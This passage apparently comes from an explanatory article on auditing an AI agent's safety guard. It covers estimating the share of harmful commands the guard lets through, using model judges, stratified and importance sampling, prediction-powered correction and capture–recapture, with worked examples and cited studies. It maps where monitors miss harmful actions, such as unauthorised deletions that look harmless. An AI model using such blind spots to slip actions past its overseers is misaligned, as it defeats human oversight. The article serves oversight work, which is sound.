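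Using an accurate judge can still require more human labels than grading answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its judgements would take four times as many human labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 usually answered correctly, so a judge that accepted nearly everything would score well without recognising many wrong answers. The best pair of judge and answering model needed about 30% fewer human labels than direct grading. That reduction assumes the researchers can find correct and incorrect answers to test the judge on without extra work.

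Failures were common in these tests, whereas harmful commands are rare. If we apply the formula from Choi and colleagues to the invented month, a model that recognises 80% of harmful commands and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones would require about eight times as many human labels as a direct spot check. The model would save labels only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.06% of harmless commands, or one in 1,600.

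Other methods estimate the failure rate and the judge's errors together. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues did this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). They combined a small set of items labelled by both people and a model judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. They used the small set to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then found the failure rate that best fitted all the data while keeping the error rates within those ranges. When there are few human labels, these limits stop the calculation from settling on implausible error rates.

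They tested this on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a chatbot. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped items by how confident the judge was. Squared error usually falls in proportion to the number of labels, so the larger gain is equivalent to having roughly 40% more human labels. That is useful, but a company with one miss in its sample needs a tenfold increase.

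Wrong ranges can also bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, an error in the assumed false alarm rate matters more than an equal error in the judge's sensitivity. In the invented month it would matter about 1,000 times as much, because the guard allowed about 1,000 harmless commands for every harmful one.

### When reviewers disagree about consent

So far we have assumed that each command has a correct label, which a reviewer could get wrong. But careful reviewers will disagree about some commands, because harm depends partly on what the user authorised, and it's unclear exactly how much a request such as "clean up old branches" covers.

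The choice of standard can change the miss rate as much as a reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the invented company considered three:

| Standard | Harmful commands allowed | Harmful commands stopped | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A vague request counts as consent | 60 | 340 | 15% |
| The company's current standard | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| The user must have named the target | 300 | 450 | 40% |

The guard's decisions are the same in every row. If one reviewer worked in March and a stricter one in April, the company could easily conclude that its guard had become worse.

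A written standard prevents much of this. It should specify whether a general request covers every item it might describe, whether permission lasts for the whole session, and whether a user who ignores an agent's announced plan has agreed to it. It should also set a minimum level of damage, since deleting a temporary file without permission may not be worth counting. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem in their test of ambiguous requests by deciding beforehand which targets each request authorised, but reviewers of real traffic have to apply a general rule to requests nobody anticipated.

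At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that false alarms were usually close to the policy's boundary and rarely ordinary content. Experts settle these cases under the written policy, then use them to clarify the policy and the model's instructions. Pinterest also records which version of the policy applied to each label and relabels older samples when needed, so that a change in the rules doesn't look like a change in behaviour.

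Having several people judge each item reduces mistakes. On items labelled by Pinterest's experts, a majority vote of three reviewers caught about 3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, and lowered the false alarm rate by 1.9 points in one policy area and 1.3 in another. A single reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the acceptable items in the first area, nearly four times the rate assumed for the invented reviewer. The test sets may have contained more borderline items than ordinary traffic does.

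The estimate also depends on how the company combines two reviewers' verdicts. Suppose each reviewer recognises 80% of harmful commands and calls 0.5% of harmless ones harmful, and they make their mistakes independently. If a command counts as harmful only when both reviewers call it harmful, the estimate is about 66 misses, or 14%. If an adjudicator checks every command that either reviewer calls harmful, the estimate is 96 misses, or 19%, and the adjudicator checks about 11 of every 1,000 commands. In practice the gain would be smaller, because Chen and Howe note that when one searcher misses a target, the other often misses it too.

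Double review also measures how much the reviewers disagree, if the company chooses the double-reviewed commands at random. Chang and Zhu couldn't estimate agreement in the care notes because only 3 of the 22 reviewed notes had two sets of judgements. Most allowed commands are obviously harmless, so two reviewers will agree on nearly all of them whatever their standards. The company should therefore look only at the commands that at least one reviewer judged harmful, and count how often the other agreed.

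## Getting a tighter estimate from the same number of reviews

A random sample of 1,000 allowed commands contains about one miss, so reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless commands. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had the same problem when they tested a classifier that blocks story passages in which a character gets hurt. People labelled 100,033 passages, and 2,447 of them described injuries. Each of four versions of the classifier missed two or three of these, too few to show which version was best.

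A company can tighten its estimate without adding reviews by concentrating on commands that are more likely to be misses, or by combining its reviews with a model's labels. The gain depends largely on how many misses the sorting method rates as harmless.

### Reviewing suspicious commands more often

Stratified sampling divides the allowed commands into groups, called strata, before anyone reviews them. The company then draws a random sample from each stratum at its own rate, scales up each result and adds them together. With two strata, where *N*, *n* and *k* again stand for commands, reviews and misses found:

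estimated misses = *N*₁ × *k*₁/*n*₁ + *N*₂ × *k*₂/*n*₂

A two-stage guard divides the allowed commands into those the fast filter passed and those it flagged but the slower check released. In the earlier example, the second group contained 9,000 commands and 60 of the 100 misses. The company can use this division if its log records whether the filter flagged each command.

Sampling both strata at the same rate would leave the standard error of the estimated number of misses at about 99, almost the same as for a simple random sample of 1,000. To get a tighter estimate, the company has to review the suspicious stratum at a higher rate. Neyman showed in 1934 that the best division makes the number of reviews in each stratum proportional to its size times its standard deviation. If a share *p* of the commands in a stratum are misses, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

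| | Commands | Misses | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged, then released** | 9,000 | 60 | 0.081 | 732 | 279 |
| **Cleared at once** | 90,000 | 40 | 0.021 | 1,897 | 721 |

Misses are 15 times as common in the first stratum, but its sampling rate is only about four times as high, because the standard deviation grows with roughly the square root of *p*. The standard error is the sum of the fifth column divided by the square root of the number of reviews:

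(732 + 1,897) / √1,000 ≈ 83 misses

That is as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,430. The gain would be much larger if the filter had flagged nearly all the misses. If 95 of the 100 misses were in the first stratum, the best split would be 578 reviews there and 422 in the second. The standard error would then fall to about 50, the same as for a simple random sample of 3,900.

### Why the nearly clean remainder sets the limit

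In the first case, the 90,000 commands that the filter cleared contain 40% of the misses but contribute 72% of the variance, because each reviewed command there represents 125 commands, compared with 32 in the suspicious stratum. If reviewers found two misses in the suspicious stratum and none among the cleared commands, the company would estimate 65 misses and a miss rate of 14%. Finding one miss among the cleared commands as well would raise the estimate to 189 misses and 32%. Even if the company reviewed all 9,000 suspicious commands and 721 of the cleared ones, the standard error would be about 71 misses.

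The company still needs to review some of the remainder, even though reviewers rarely find misses there. If it spent all 1,000 reviews on the suspicious stratum, it would estimate 60 misses on average, with a standard error of 23, and a miss rate of 13%. This would look like the most precise result so far, but it would leave out the 40 misses in the remainder, and more reviews of the suspicious stratum would never reveal them.

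Sampling the remainder too lightly causes a related problem. The standard error of 50 assumes that the remainder contains only five misses, which the company doesn't know. Its 422 reviews there would almost certainly find none, and by the rule of three the remainder could still contain up to about 640. If 721 reviews found no misses, that upper limit would be about 370. A simple random sample of 1,000 with no misses would put the limit for the whole log at 296. A company that mainly wants to rule out a high miss rate should therefore keep more reviews in the remainder than Neyman's rule suggests.

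*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how much a large unflagged group can matter. A language model read 35,618 job adverts to identify remote jobs for a study of pay. About 95% of the adverts it flagged were for remote jobs, so checking only those would have found little wrong. But the model missed 55% of the adverts that employers had marked as remote. The jobs it missed paid more than those it caught, which helped make the estimated pay advantage of remote work nearly 40% too low. Removing the misses eliminated this error, but removing the false alarms did not.

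Farahat divided an audit of 650 adverts between flagged and unflagged ones. The largest group was 28,500 unflagged adverts with no keyword suggesting remote work. The first reviews in this group found no remote jobs, but the sample was so small that up to 3.3% of the group, or about 940 adverts, could still have been remote. After 336 reviews still found none, the limit was below 0.9%, or about 250 adverts. This ruled out errors large enough to change the results.

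### Setting the rates without knowing where the misses are

Neyman's rule requires the standard deviation in each stratum, which depends on the share of misses that the company is trying to estimate. The usual solution is to estimate the standard deviations from a small first sample, called a pilot, and use them to allocate the remaining reviews. However, if the pilot contains no misses from a stratum, that stratum's estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns it no further reviews.

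Farahat avoids this by using the rule-of-three limit in place of zero. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each stratum's pilot results. Either method keeps every stratum in the sample, but neither can reveal differences that the pilot was too small to detect. If the company's pilot covered 100 suspicious commands and 200 from the remainder, it would find no misses about half the time. In that case, the formula with rule-of-three limits would assign 88% of further reviews to the remainder, which contains 91% of the commands. The company would then sample both strata at nearly the same rate, with almost no gain.

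Results from earlier months would be a better guide, as long as the guard and the traffic hadn't changed much. Developers' tests, such as the one that gave the 60% share in the example, can help too.

Wei and colleagues tested such designs on the comments that their keyword filter had left up, using a second classifier to sort them by how toxic they seemed. The best designs needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling, while the worst needed no fewer. Toxic comments were about 40 times as common in those comments as misses are in the invented month. When the researchers made toxic comments rarer, adding strata didn't help, because each stratum had too few labels to estimate its standard deviation.

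A company could also set the sampling rates from a model's confidence, but this can make the estimate less accurate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tried it on 19 question-answering systems, where people judged whether cited evidence supported each answer. Compared with sampling every stratum at the same rate, the average squared error ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher. In the worst case, an automatic judge rated the answers in its top-scoring stratum as almost certain to be supported, so the rule cut the number of human labels there from 25 to 5. People found that the evidence supported only 77% of those answers. A guard can also assign high confidence to a wrong classification, so the company should set a minimum rate for every stratum.

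### An audit of accepted medical claims

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) combines a full review of flagged items with a small stratified sample of accepted ones. In the system studied, one language model answers questions about heart disease and another, the checker, compares each claim with medical guidelines. The researchers audited all 606 claims the checker flagged on its first pass and found that 284 (47%) were real errors.

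To look for errors the checker had missed, a stronger model reviewed 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. A doctor who saw neither model's verdict then reviewed all 11 and a random 89 of the other 289.

| | Share of accepted claims | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Disputed by the stronger model** | 11/300 | 11 | 3 |
| **Not disputed** | 289/300 | 89 | 2 |

Weighting each stratum by its share gives an error rate of 3.2% among accepted claims:

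11/300 × 3/11 + 289/300 × 2/89 ≈ 3.2%

The 95% interval was 0.7% to 6.7%. Pooling the raw counts would have given 5%.

The 3.2% is a share of accepted claims, so it corresponds to a guard's omission rate, although Masimov and colleagues call it a miss rate. That rate implies about 452 errors among the 14,274 accepted claims, compared with the 284 that the checker caught. The checker therefore missed roughly 61% of all errors, or between 25% and 77% at the limits of the interval. These percentages are approximate because the audit covered contradictions with the guidelines, while the doctor judged clinical correctness.

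The disputed claims were 12 times as likely to be wrong as the others, so the stronger model was useful for finding errors. But the disputed claims account for less than a third of the estimated total number of errors. The rest of the estimate comes from two claims that neither model had objected to, each representing about 155 errors.

### Giving each command its own chance of review

Importance sampling takes stratification further by giving every command its own chance of review, based on a score for how likely it is to be harmful. Each reviewed command gets a weight of one divided by that chance, as in the basic estimator. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) recommend importance sampling for measuring recall when harmful items are rare, because a simple random sample would have to be very large.

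One miss with a very large weight can dominate the estimate. Suppose the company reviews one in five of the 4,800 commands with the highest scores and one in 2,000 of the other 94,200, about 1,000 reviews in all, and that each group contains 50 misses. In most months, reviewers would find about 10 misses in the first group and none in the second, so the company would estimate 50 misses and a miss rate of 11%. About one month in 40, reviewers would find a miss among the 47 commands they check in the second group, and it would count as 2,000. The estimate would jump to about 2,050 misses and a miss rate of 84%.

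The estimated number of misses would be exactly right on average over many months, but badly wrong in every month. The usual months are more dangerous because they look normal. Setting a minimum chance of review of 1 in 200 would limit the largest weight to 200, but would require about 470 reviews in the second group.

Marchant and Rubinstein use an adaptive version, which updates the chances as labels come in:

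1. Score every item and turn the scores into chances of review.
2. Draw a small batch using those chances.
3. Label the batch, recording the weight of each item.
4. Update the scores using the new labels, then draw the next batch.

Each label keeps the weight from its own batch, so later changes to the scores don't distort the earlier results. The estimate provably approaches the true value as the number of labels grows. In six of seven test cases, the method did better than or about as well as simple random sampling, stratified sampling, non-adaptive importance sampling and an earlier adaptive method.

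Adaptation would probably help a guard team less. With 1,000 reviews and only a few misses, the team would learn little between batches, so the result would depend mostly on the original scores. Reusing the early labels can also make confidence intervals too narrow. When Liu and colleagues used pilot labels both to set the later rates and to calculate the final estimate, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

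A sampling design can also give accurate estimates but wide intervals. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) tested ways of sampling simulated bank transfers, of which about one in 1,000 was money laundering. They kept every illicit transfer and sampled the legitimate ones, favouring those that looked suspicious. Their estimates of F1, a score that combines precision and recall, were typically within 2.6 percentage points of the true value, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points when they sampled legitimate transfers uniformly. But the 95% intervals were 27 to 55 points wide. A guard team would have a harder task because it doesn't know which commands are harmful, so it can't make sure they are all in the sample.

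### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

In prediction-powered inference, a model labels every allowed command and people label a random sample of the same commands. The differences between the two sets of labels in the sample are then used to correct the model's total:

corrected misses = misses according to the model + *N*/*n* × (misses found by people − misses according to the model in the sample)

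The model reviewer's total of 574 in the previous section consisted of 80 real misses and 494 false alarms. The correction averages −474, so the corrected estimate averages 100. That average would be the same however bad the model was, as long as people choose the sample at random and label it correctly.

With 1,000 human labels, however, the standard error would be about 225, more than twice what it would be if the company ignored the model, because the sample has to measure the 494 false alarms as well as the misses. Giving the model's labels less weight can reduce this error. The best weight here, about 14%, lowers the standard error to 94, but the company would have to estimate that weight from a sample with about one miss.

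The same labels are far more useful for splitting the commands into strata. The 574 flagged commands contain 80 misses, and the other 98,426 contain 20. Neyman's rule assigns 124 reviews to the first group and 876 to the second.

| How the company uses 1,000 human reviews | Standard error (misses) |
|---|---:|
| Simple random sample | 99 |
| Model's labels, fully corrected | 225 |
| Model's labels, corrected with the best weight | 94 |
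| Model's labels used as strata | 51 |

If the model recognised only 30 of the misses, the last figure would rise to 87. The estimate would still be right on average, because people would keep sampling the commands the model had passed.

Correction adds nothing when the strata follow the model's yes-or-no labels, because every command in a stratum has the same label. Liu and colleagues found that it also adds little when the strata are based on detailed scores. Without grouping by score, one form of correction reduced the squared error by 5.5% to 38.4% in eight comparisons of human preferences. After they divided the items into ten strata by score, even the best fixed correction reduced it by only 1.0% to 5.3% across their main tests.

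Combining the two methods can still help when a model makes different mistakes in different kinds of text. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, simulated studies in which a model scored 1,000 documents and people rescored some of them. Stratifying the human sample helped most when the model scored some strata too high and others too low. When the model's errors were similar across strata, stratifying did not help but did little harm. A guard team might sample deletions and network requests separately if its model tended to miss harmful commands of one type and flag harmless commands of the other.

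A better model also gives a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels. Farahat simulated many audits of the job adverts. When the model caught 45% of the remote jobs and every group of unflagged adverts had the same sampling rate, the corrected estimate of remote jobs' pay advantage was no more precise than one from the human labels alone. Adding a simple rule based on the advert's location raised the share caught to 72%. The corrected estimate was then roughly as precise as one from human labels alone in an audit 1.8 times as large. Having the model label more adverts couldn't replace human labels, because the audit's size limited how precisely it could measure the model's errors.

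### Estimating the misses from two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and checking what share of a second catch is marked. This method, capture–recapture, can also estimate how many harmful commands two detectors both missed. The 400 harmful commands that the guard stopped are the first catch. For the second catch, the company runs another detector on all 100,000 commands and has people remove its false alarms.

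If the second detector is equally good at recognising the commands that the guard caught and those it missed, then:

estimated misses = misses the second detector found / share of harmful stops it recognised

The formula requires no random sample, but it depends entirely on that assumption. In each row below, the guard actually missed 100 commands.

| Second detector recognises | Misses it finds | Estimated misses | Estimated miss rate |
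|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% of harmful stops, 60% of misses | 60 | 60 / 0.60 = 100 | 20% |
| 95% of harmful stops, 30% of misses | 30 | 30 / 0.95 ≈ 32 | 7% |
| 40% of harmful stops, 80% of misses | 80 | 80 / 0.40 = 200 | 33% |

The second row shows the most likely problem for a guard, using the previous section's example of a model that fails on the same commands as the guard. In capture–recapture, their agreement counts as evidence that few commands escaped. The third row shows the opposite case, a detector that specialises in catching what the guard misses. The company can't tell from the two detectors' counts alone which row applies.

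The medical audit gives a rough idea of how large the error can be. Masimov and colleagues didn't use capture–recapture, but their figures are detailed enough to try it. The stronger model confirmed 234 of the 284 errors the checker had caught, or 82%. Scaling up the three disputed errors suggests the stronger model would have found about 143 of the errors the checker accepted. The formula gives 143 / 0.82, or about 174 accepted errors. Both models would have missed 31 of these.

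The doctor's blind review suggests that about 309 errors escaped both models, ten times the earlier figure of 31. This estimate comes from only two wrong claims, and its 95% interval runs from about 40 to 1,100, but even the lower limit is above 31. The two models received the same instructions and guideline passages, so a missing or misleading passage could have led both to accept the same error. With a third detector, statisticians could estimate some kinds of dependence, but they still could not count the harmful commands that look harmless to all three.
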